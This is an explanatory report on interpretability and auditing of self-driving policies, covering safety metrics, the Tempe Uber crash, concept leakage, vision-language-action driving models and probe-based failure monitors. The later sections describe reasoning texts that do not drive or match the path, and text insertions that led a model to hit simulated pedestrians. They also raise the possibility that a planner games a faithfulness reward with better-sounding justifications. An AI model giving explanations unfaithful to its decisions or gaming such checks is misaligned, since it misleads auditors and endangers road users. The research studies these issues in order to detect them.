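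The proof doesn't determine the parameters. If the car assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder, it is prepared for more situations but has to drive more defensively. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic couldn't flow if cars had to allow for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, so whether 15 m counts as safe is partly a policy decision. An auditor can at least read the assumed values and dispute them.

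RSS also defines responsibility rather than danger. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent all of them from hitting it, and RSS only aims to ensure that the car doesn't cause a crash. *PRISMA* calls the measure unsuitable where drivers don't follow RSS's description of "correct" driving.

### How well these measures predict crashes

Road-safety researchers call such quantities surrogate safety measures because they stand in for crashes, which are too rare to study easily. They are fairly good at identifying dangerous roads. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) compared low two-dimensional TTC values during 1,472 lane changes with 1,361 recorded crashes on Michigan highways and found a significant correlation. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) presents hard braking, recorded by connected cars, as an indicator of crash risk on road segments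 in California and Virginia. A Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, found near-crashes useful for studying high- and moderate-severity crashes, after people rated each event by hand.

A driving policy has to judge the risk in the next few seconds, which is harder than finding a dangerous stretch of road. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that researchers disagree on when a time-to-collision (TTC) between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds signals danger, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It concludes that measures like TTC can rank encounters by severity but can't reliably give the absolute risk.

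Cheng and colleagues tested the measures on individual encounters, using reconstructions of 658 real crashes and 44,180 potential conflicts that didn't end in a crash. They also proposed a new measure, evasive acceleration. It is the smallest constant change in the two road users' relative motion, in any direction, that would prevent a collision:

$$\text{EA} = \min \lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{r}(\tau)+\tfrac12\mathbf{a}\tau^2 \text{ never enters the collision set}$$

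Here **r**(τ) is the relative position τ seconds from now if neither road user reacts, and the collision set contains every relative position in which their outlines overlap. The car closing at 20 m/s on another car 40 m ahead would need to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision by braking alone. If both cars are 2 m wide, it could instead move 2 m sideways within 2 seconds, so its evasive acceleration is only about 1 m/s². This assumes there is room to move sideways, since the measure ignores road layout and other traffic.

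To compare the measures fairly, the team set their warning thresholds so that each gave a false alarm in the same share of harmless conflicts. They then recorded how long before each crash a lasting warning began. They also calculated how much each measure reduced the uncertainty about whether an encounter would end in a crash, averaged over the last three seconds.

| Measure | Median warning, 10% false alarms | Median warning, 0.5% false alarms | Uncertainty removed |
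|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 21% |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 21% |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 40% |
| Two-dimensional required deceleration | 1.3 s | 0.6 s | 38% |
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.1 s | 54% |

In city traffic, the 10% setting would produce an alert about every four minutes and the 0.5% setting about every 77 minutes. At the stricter setting, TTC typically gives a lasting warning 0.3 seconds before impact, when braking can do little. Even a tenth of a second before impact, TTC removes only 31% of the uncertainty, probably because its formula is meant for car-following and misses many side crashes.

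Cheng and colleagues invented the measure that did best, so an independent test would be useful. The crashes and the harmless conflicts also came from different datasets, which may make them easier to tell apart. But that would affect every measure, so it doesn't obviously explain why TTC did so badly.

The results are evidence against TTC more than against engineered features in general. Evasive acceleration is also an engineered feature, with a formula and a physical meaning, and a policy that receives positions, sizes and velocities has enough information to compute any measure in the table. A policy that receives only TTC can't distinguish the 4 m gap from the 40 m one. But even evasive acceleration, the best measure, has the original blind spot, since it is zero when two cars drive at a steady 20 m/s with 15 m between them. Of the measures above, only RSS and the what-if version of TTC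 can flag that gap, because they include an assumption about what the leader might do.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with a person behind the wheel to supervise. Its software recorded a class and a predicted path for each object it detected, in terms that engineers could read. From those records, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds:

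| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
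| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When a class lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after continuously tracking that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

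Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths crossed the SUV's, so a TTC calculated from them would have been infinite. When the software first detected her, she was about 107 m away, and the SUV could have stopped in time by braking gently, at 1.8 m/s². By 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m remained, and stopping would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s².

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s². In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that, it braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and started to slow the SUV gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

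Other protections had failed too. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

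The readable records led to specific repairs. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time.

The same readability had not prevented the crash. Uber's vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had met jaywalking pedestrians during testing. The operators' training course also covered jaywalking pedestrians. Engineers could have found the fault before the crash by checking what the software would predict for one.

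### A correct input used for the wrong reason

An accurate input can also make a policy drive badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard hidden. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly even though it has more information.

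Training might not reveal the mistake. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, a camera records ten frames per second, and the light follows the brake pedal by one frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on would match the driver in 598 of 600 frames. It would miss the first frame of braking and continue for one frame too long. When the policy drives by itself, the light starts off and only braking can turn it on, so the policy never brakes.

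The light turns on when the driver brakes, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the actual road hazard as the cause of the braking. The light is therefore a good guide to the hazard while the human drives, but no longer once the policy is in control.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simpler tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs. One task was MountainCar, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations kept out of training, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or failed completely.

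In a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a network that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't. But when the networks drove, the one that received the path covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. Although a car's recent path is easy for a person to understand, the network still used it wrongly. A planner that receives time to collision (TTC) and its own current braking could make the same mistake.

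### Testing for these faults

Defenders of engineered inputs can reply that people can at least see and test for such faults. An auditor can tell from the formula alone that TTC is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed. To check for the brake-light error, the auditor can hold TTC at 10 seconds, switch the light input from off to on and see whether the car brakes.

De Haan and colleagues automated this kind of test. They trained one network that could act with any of its inputs switched off, tried different combinations of inputs, and kept the combination that earned the most reward. In MountainCar and a hopping-robot task, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. The number of combinations grows from 8 with three inputs to about a billion with 30, so the team searched larger sets by scoring each input separately instead of trying every combination.

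They also tested whether keeping the inputs separate helps. In one version of MountainCar, they mixed the three inputs so that each number contained some information from all of them. The score, which is better when closer to zero, fell from −137 to −145 when the method chose inputs by trying them out, and from −140 to −165 when it used an expert's answers. This is evidence for the defenders' reply, although the problem is very small. The method also worked on Pong images that another network had compressed into 30 learned numbers, so the inputs don't all need names.

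Researchers can run similar tests on end-to-end policies by editing images, but this takes more effort. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, digitally removed a pedestrian from 246 recorded scenes and compared the plans of six policies before and after. They also darkened the original images to resemble night, which shouldn't change the correct plan. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the images after removal, a problem that doesn't arise when an auditor changes the value of an engineered feature.

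In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where that person went. Adding the pedestrian back produced a clear avoiding response in only 15 of them, or 1.9%. For every policy, darkening the image changed the plan more on average than removing the pedestrian did. One policy, DiffusionDrive, planned to travel only about half as far as the human driver, which can make a policy look careful even if it hardly responds to pedestrians.

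These were open-loop tests, and the recorded cars were mostly stationary. To create more dangerous cases, Yang and colleagues set the policies' speed input to 4 or 8 m/s, which may have disrupted some policies' outputs. At the recorded speeds, only 53 cases were relevant, and one produced a clear avoiding response. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the test revealed a possible fault that a leaderboard score would hide, and it did not require reading the networks' internal numbers.

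Physical tests can also work without access to the software. After the Tempe crash, Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the scene on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, a standard Volvo of the same model as the crashed car, with its emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

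## Whether stated concepts and reasons are what the decision used

A learned concept, unlike time-to-collision, has no formula that ties it to its name. The model learns how to compute the concept's value during training, and that value may include any other information that helps the decision, which is how leakage arises.

### A brake light inside "vehicle close"

Suppose a concept called "vehicle close" has a value from 0 to 1, and the next layer makes the policy brake whenever the value is above 0.85. When a car is close ahead with its brake lights on, the value is 0.90 and the policy brakes. When the same car is at the same distance with its brake lights off, the value is 0.80 and the policy doesn't brake. An auditor finds "vehicle close" correctly recorded in both logs, but neither log mentions the brake lights, which changed the decision.

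Checking the concept's accuracy won't reveal that its value also encodes the brake lights. If any value above 0.5 counts as "close", the network is right in both scenes. Joint training also does little to prevent this encoding. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, when people have labelled the car as close, a value of 0.90 gives a penalty of 0.105 and a value of 0.80 gives 0.223, for an average of 0.164. A value of 0.85 in both scenes would give 0.163. Encoding the brake lights therefore adds less than 0.002 to the concept error, so even a small improvement in braking can outweigh it.

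Correcting the concept can also mislead. Suppose an auditor investigating why the car didn't brake changes the 0.80 to 1, and the policy then brakes. The network's estimate of closeness was fine, but the auditor would naturally conclude that the network had underestimated how close the car was.

Rounding the concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the next layer closes this channel. Both scenes then give a 1, and the policy brakes in both. This changes the policy's behaviour, and engineers who want it to respond to brake lights will have to add a concept for them.

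Researchers raised the problem within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues, both from 2021, for the point that leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and less useful to correct. According to Debole and colleagues, earlier studies proposed keeping only the concepts that should be irrelevant to a task and measuring how accurate the decisions remain. If a policy could still brake correctly from "tree beside the road" alone, the value of that concept would have to carry information about something other than trees. Debole and colleagues' own example is a classifier that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young" and uses it to help recognise men.

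### Measuring leakage

Newer measures use mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

where *C_i* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ_i* is the network's value and *Y* is the right decision. Take a set of recordings in which the car ahead is always close, its brake lights are on half the time, and braking is right only when they are on. The true value of "vehicle close" is always 1, so it gives 0 bits about the decision. The network's value is 0.90 or 0.80 and settles the decision completely, which is 1 bit. All of that bit is leakage. Information can also leak between concepts, for example if "vehicle close" reads slightly higher when a cyclist is near.

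Debole and colleagues compute their score from prediction accuracy alone. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the decision, from weakest to strongest. They then add concepts in that order and compare how well the learned values and the true labels predict the decision. The score is 0 if the learned values never predict it better than the true labels, and approaches 1 if they predict it much better.

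Researchers can't measure mutual information in a network directly, so they train another model to estimate it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) that the choice of estimator affects how stable the estimate is. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they controlled the amount of leakage. On real images, a low score could simply mean that the estimator missed the leakage.

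*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two leakage measures for four designs, each from a single training run. Zero means no leakage.

| Design | Extra information about the decision | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

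A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that this can make the model less interpretable than the standard design, and the doubled scores are consistent with this. ECBM looks almost perfect only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

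### Two claims about a concept layer

People who call a concept layer faithful may mean that the decision passes through the layer or that the values in it match their names. ECBM's score shows why the difference matters, because its concept values carry almost no extra information, but the decision doesn't depend on them. In the brake-light example, the decision passes through "vehicle close", but the value doesn't match its name.

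An auditor needs one test for whether the decision passes through the concept layer and another for what the concept values mean. For the first, the auditor can hold every concept value fixed and change the image. If the decision changes, it is using information that bypasses the concepts. A standard concept bottleneck passes this test by design. The driving model that Echterhoff and colleagues built would fail a similar test that varied the history of speed, steering and gap, because that history enters the model alongside the concepts. To check meaning, the auditor can collect scenes with the same true label, such as "close", and check whether the network's value for that concept still predicts anything else about them.

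### What the cures cost

Rounding produces "hard" concepts. In the recordings with a close car, rounding would cut the accuracy of the braking decision from 100% to 50%, and adding a concept for brake lights would restore it. The accuracy lost by closing a leak therefore partly measures what the concept list lacks.

Independent training has a similar effect to rounding, because the decision layer cannot learn to use a difference between 0.80 and 0.90. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, independently trained models misidentified more birds than jointly trained ones. This result is harder to interpret, because leakage may explain some of the gap but joint training also has other advantages.

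Hard concepts also discard real uncertainty. If a half-hidden cyclist gets a value of 0.4, rounding turns it into 0 and the car may not slow down at all. Rounding doesn't stop every leak either, because a network could set "cyclist near" to 1 whenever it detects brake lights. But that value would be wrong whenever no cyclist was near, so an ordinary accuracy check could find it.

Another approach is to give the extra information its own channel, by letting the decision use learned features alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* lists a 2022 design by Havasi and colleagues as one that does this. When Echterhoff and colleagues added features from an opaque image network to their driving concepts, the steering error fell by about half, both on highways and in cities. The error in the predicted gap rose, by about a seventh in cities and to two and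 a half times its former size on highways. Their results were erratic, so they are only a rough guide to how useful such a channel would be in driving. If the pattern held, engineers could let learned features affect steering but not braking, which would keep the braking decision open to audit through the concepts.

A penalty during training restricts the values less than rounding does. It draws on the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation is sufficient (it keeps everything relevant) and minimal (it keeps nothing else). The values 0.90 and 0.80 in the brake-light example aren't minimal, because they distinguish scenes that are equally close. Penalizing the extra information would push the two values together while still allowing a value of 0.4 for a cyclist who is hard to see. The loss of accuracy again depends on what the list lacks, and a weak penalty leaves some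 of the leak in place.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some recent driving policies output reasons as sentences instead of concept values. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a short text and produce a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's version, which writes a "chain of causation" linking what it detects to a manoeuvre, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". The developers used reinforcement learning to "enforce reasoning-action consistency". Outside researchers have mostly tested the released Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The released Alpamayo-R1 apparently lacks that training step, while Alpamayo 1.5 includes it.

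A sentence like this is easier for a passenger to understand than a concept value, but it gives an auditor a weaker guarantee about what the decision used. The part of Alpamayo that draws the path receives visual features as well as the text, so visual information can affect the path without appearing in the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, points out that in some designs the path doesn't depend on the text. The model produces the text and the path from the same visual features, and the text may only explain the action afterwards.

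Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two senses of faithfulness. Reasoning is mechanistically faithful if it produces the action. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the model must have no way to recover the original plan from the image. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the scene, text and path to be consistent, which people can judge without intervening. Foutter and colleagues show that mechanistic faithfulness implies consistency, but not the reverse. A model could choose its path from the image and then write a text that fits. Alpamayo can't fully meet the mechanistic standard because its visual side channel lets the image affect the path without going through the text, though researchers can still measure how much the text influences the path.

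### Whether the text and the path agree

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) made the most careful check of agreement between text and path, judging 150 pairs from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They first judged the text alone, counting it as reliable if it fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. A third of the texts failed, usually because they cited something the images didn't support, such as a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. Texts about following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but texts about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

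Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning even if the text never influenced the path. Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor to detect mismatches. Their best version used a large language model as the judge and caught 21 of the 26, with four false positives. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The monitor isn't a complete safety check, because an unsafe path can match its text, as five of 15 did in a separate set of unsafe paths from hazardous scenes.

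The monitor needed lane positions to check whether the car's path matched the model's text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, even though the car moved left within its lane as described, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. Without lane positions, the same judge produced 15 false positives instead of four.

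Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. They judged direction by the side on which the path ended, so a small nudge on a curve could easily count as a contradiction. Another model, AutoVLA, went in its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset, but it also receives a driving instruction, which may have shaped both its text and its path.

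Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 300 times across 100 driving scenarios. They report an average consistency of 48.3% between the model's reasoning and its actions, and found that the reasoning matched the scene 42.5% of the time. According to Yu and colleagues, the study relied on keywords and simple rules about motion, so curved roads may also have lowered the consistency figure.

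Models that are better at answering questions about causes don't seem to drive better either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about recorded scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 got 36.9%, though answers in the wrong format counted as errors. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on these questions and error in the planned path was −0.1. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and comparing models can't show whether the text influences the path within any one of them.

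### Whether changing the text changes the path

To test that influence, Manalu and colleagues replaced a model's text with an edited version and had it plan again from the same images. Because any change of wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average change in the path, in metres.

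| Model | Text deleted | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did, while Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. A false decision in the text moved Alpamayo's path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, but deleting the text changed the path hardly more than rewording it. Alpamayo therefore seems to drive much the same with no text as with its own, so the explanation an auditor usually reads may have made little difference to its driving.

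Blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, and Manalu and colleagues may be too quick to treat a small effect as a fault. If the text is an instruction to speed up and the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests at Uber in a driving simulator. They first measured how often each model's text agreed with its changes in speed. ORION's agreed most often, between 74% and 100% of the time depending on the scenario and distance. They then inserted a text that had accompanied braking throughout a drive on an empty road, which shortened ORION's planned path by 0.44 m on average. Shuffling the words of that text into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. ORION's text agreed with its driving because both responded to the same images, and the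 meaning of the text had no detectable role.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On the same empty road, text about a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 m less than it otherwise would have. Inserting the model's own text by the same procedure changed nothing, so the insertion itself didn't cause the braking. The team then placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text to the effect that the road was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped for a stationary car every time. Without the inserted text, it stopped for every obstacle.

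The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper bound. Chembu and colleagues found no effect when they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with contradictory reasons, but they tested only one scene. The three results are compatible if the text matters mainly when the images leave the decision unclear.

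Editing the images instead of the text gives a more encouraging result for the text. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck. In every case they checked, the new text no longer relied on the missing object, but the new path didn't always match the new text. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj that degraded Alpamayo-R1's sensor data. The model's path moved 5.3 times as far when the text changed as when it didn't. A change in the text is therefore a good sign of trouble, but the degraded images could have caused both changes.

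Making the text more influential may not be an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a policy that closely follows its reasoning will also act on the mistakes in it, and that ignoring the reasoning avoids this but makes the explanations untrustworthy. Yu and colleagues found a third of Alpamayo 1.5's texts unreliable, so a path that strictly followed them could well be more dangerous than the present one.

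### Training for agreement

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning and its link to the path together. They first compared 200 answers from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the path often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse. For their own planner, they trained a second network to check five links, including whether the scene supports the description, whether the description supports the stated reason, and whether the path fits that reason. They rewarded the planner for passing these checks and for staying close to the human driver's path.

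On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for its path. The average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 m. Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels for training the checker and judged the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences. Foutter and colleagues also used AI to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner gave an appropriate response in both text and path in 7.6% of these scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5.

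This training rewards only behavioural faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could earn the reward by writing better justifications for a path it would have chosen anyway.

### The case for an imperfect layer

Defenders of named concepts can still argue that a flawed concept layer is better than none, because people can test it. Uyterlinde and colleagues regard the ability to correct a concept and recompute the decision as a crucial benefit of the design. A correction can also expose leakage. If it makes the decision worse, as it did in one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, the decision layer probably relies on something other than the named concepts.

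The brake-light leak is just as testable. An auditor can edit the brake lights in an image without changing the distance and see "vehicle close" rise from 0.80 to 0.90. The auditor would have to suspect brake lights first, but the leakage measures can show that a concept carries extra information before anyone knows what that information is. Engineers can then add the missing concept or retrain with hard concepts.

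This reply is stronger for concept values than for sentences. A concept value can be compared with a true label, and a standard bottleneck computes the decision only from concept values. Alpamayo can use the images directly when it plans a path, so a sentence may have played no part in the decision even if it passes every consistency check. Researchers can still intervene on the sentence, as Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues did, but the results apply to the kinds of scene they tested and may differ on another road.

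## What has been found inside learned driving policies

Designers build concept layers and written reasons into some driving policies for people to read. Many end-to-end policies have neither, so an auditor has to work out after training what the internal numbers mean. Researchers have been trying to do this since at least 2017.

### Heat maps of the camera image

Early attempts used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, made them for PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turned one camera image into a steering command. Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces a stack of grids, with high values where the layer has detected some pattern. The team averaged the grids in each layer. Starting at the top layer, they enlarged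 the average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result down to the image, so a region stayed bright only if it was active in every layer.

The maps marked lane lines, the lower edges of cars, the grass beside an unmarked road, and a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as Bojarski and colleagues knew, had never appeared in training. To check that these regions controlled the steering, they shifted them sideways in 200 images and left everything else in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. Because they had first widened each region by 30 pixels, the test can't separate the effect of a lane line from that of the road next to it.

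An attention map can highlight parts of an image that have little effect on the steering, even though the network uses the map in its own calculation. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built a steering network that divides the image into 200 cells and multiplies each cell's features by a weight. They then blanked out each cluster of heavily weighted cells in turn and measured the effect on the steering. On two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the clusters were spurious. The weights have to cover any place that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, because only later layers establish whether it does.

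Without such a test, a map can look right without reflecting how the network works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that some methods produce maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using the network. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that some of the evidence against these methods may result from the tasks used to test them. But they agree that nobody has a good way to evaluate saliency maps beyond looking at them.

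Even a correct heat map shows only a location. If it highlights the back of a car 30 m ahead, the policy may be using the gap, the brake lights or the width of the rear window, and the map would look the same in each case. Policies that rely on these different cues could behave very differently behind an unlit trailer. The Pong player that ignored the ball also had sensible heat maps.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, produced sharper maps by adding a training term that pushes a network's feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. Their policy also committed fewer infractions in the CARLA driving simulator. Their method still explains a command by highlighting image regions.

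### Looking for a known quantity with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity out of a network. They freeze the policy, record the numbers **z** in one layer over many scenes with a known gap, and fit

$$\text{gap} \approx \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

If the fitted formula also works on new scenes, the layer contains the gap in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) calls such information "linearly accessible". The study never splits frames from the same video between the training and test sets, because a probe could then score well by recognising the video.

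A probe can recover a quantity that the policy doesn't use. For example, a layer might hold two numbers, where the gap in metres is five times their sum and the next layer sets the braking to the first number minus the second. A probe can read the gap perfectly from this layer, but the gap has no effect on the braking. Going from (4, 2) to (5, 3) raises the gap from 30 m to 40 m and leaves the braking at 2 m/s².

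To compute time-to-collision, a network needs the gap between the two cars and both their speeds. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) looked for speeds in general-purpose vision-language models and in Alpamayo 1.5. Probes read the car's own speed from the general-purpose models' layers with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h. When asked in words, the same models were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h, so their answers were less accurate than the speed information in their layers. An error of 5 km/h in the car's own speed could change the running example's time-to-collision from 5 seconds to as little as 4.1 or as much as 6.5, even if the gap and the leader's speed were exact.

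The speed of other vehicles was only weakly present. Alpamayo 1.5, which had driving-specific training, did better on this. Its results may be inflated, though, because its training data included material derived from nuScenes, the dataset that supplied the test scenes. A weak probe result also doesn't prove that the quantity is absent, because a layer can hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

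Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested whether the policy used the information their probes detected. Their policies receive lists of vehicles rather than images, so a representation can be hard to interpret even when every input is an engineered feature. The probes predicted which of 64 cells around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Because some of that information is obvious from the input, the team subtracted the score of a probe trained on the raw input from the probes' scores.

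As training data increased, probes recovered more information from the policies' layers about where other vehicles would go, but mostly in easy cases such as driving straight. In near-collisions, the prediction for the vehicle that mattered often formed too late. Jeon and colleagues then edited the internal numbers to correct a wrong prediction. In one scene, the policy had mispredicted a car driving alongside, and its own plan curved when it should have gone straight. After the edit, the plan straightened. They read the plan with a probe too, so the result shows that the prediction and the plan are linked inside the network, but not that the car would have driven more safely.

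In a simpler experiment, the team removed other vehicles from the simulation. This should have made driving easier, but the policies drove worse. They had apparently come to rely on traffic that was irrelevant to their route.

### A probe as an alarm

A probe can also predict failures directly. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three frozen policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, to predict a failure within the next two seconds. Failures included collisions, running a red light or stop sign, and leaving the route. The policies controlled the car in simulation on 220 Bench2Drive routes, and the team kept 44 for testing.

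They set the alarm to go off in at most 5% of frames with no failure ahead, and compared it with three monitors that use the policy's outputs, such as one that checks whether successive plans agree. For each measure, the table gives the best result of the three monitors.

| Policy | Failures caught, probe | Failures caught, best other monitor | Average warning, probe | Average warning, best other monitor |
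|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 51% | 0.70 s | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 57% | 1.12 s | 0.77 s |
| VAD | 71% | 74% | 1.23 s | 1.16 s |

The averages count a missed failure as zero seconds, and the probes missed between a quarter and a half of the failures. For the failures they caught, the warning came roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead. At 50 km/h a car covers about 19 m in 1.4 seconds, and hard braking at 7 m/s² stops it in 14 m, so an average warning could prevent a collision with a stationary object if the brakes responded at once. The simulator runs at 20 steps per second, so a 5% false-alarm rate means that the probes wrongly flag an average of one frame per second of safe driving, although these frames probably come in bursts.

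Reading the internals helped clearly for UniAD but only slightly for the other two policies. The probes kept working on new routes. With thresholds fixed in advance, they caught 69% to 72% of failures on a second set of Bench2Drive routes and 50% to 68% on a small set from another benchmark. They add less than 3% to each policy's computing time.

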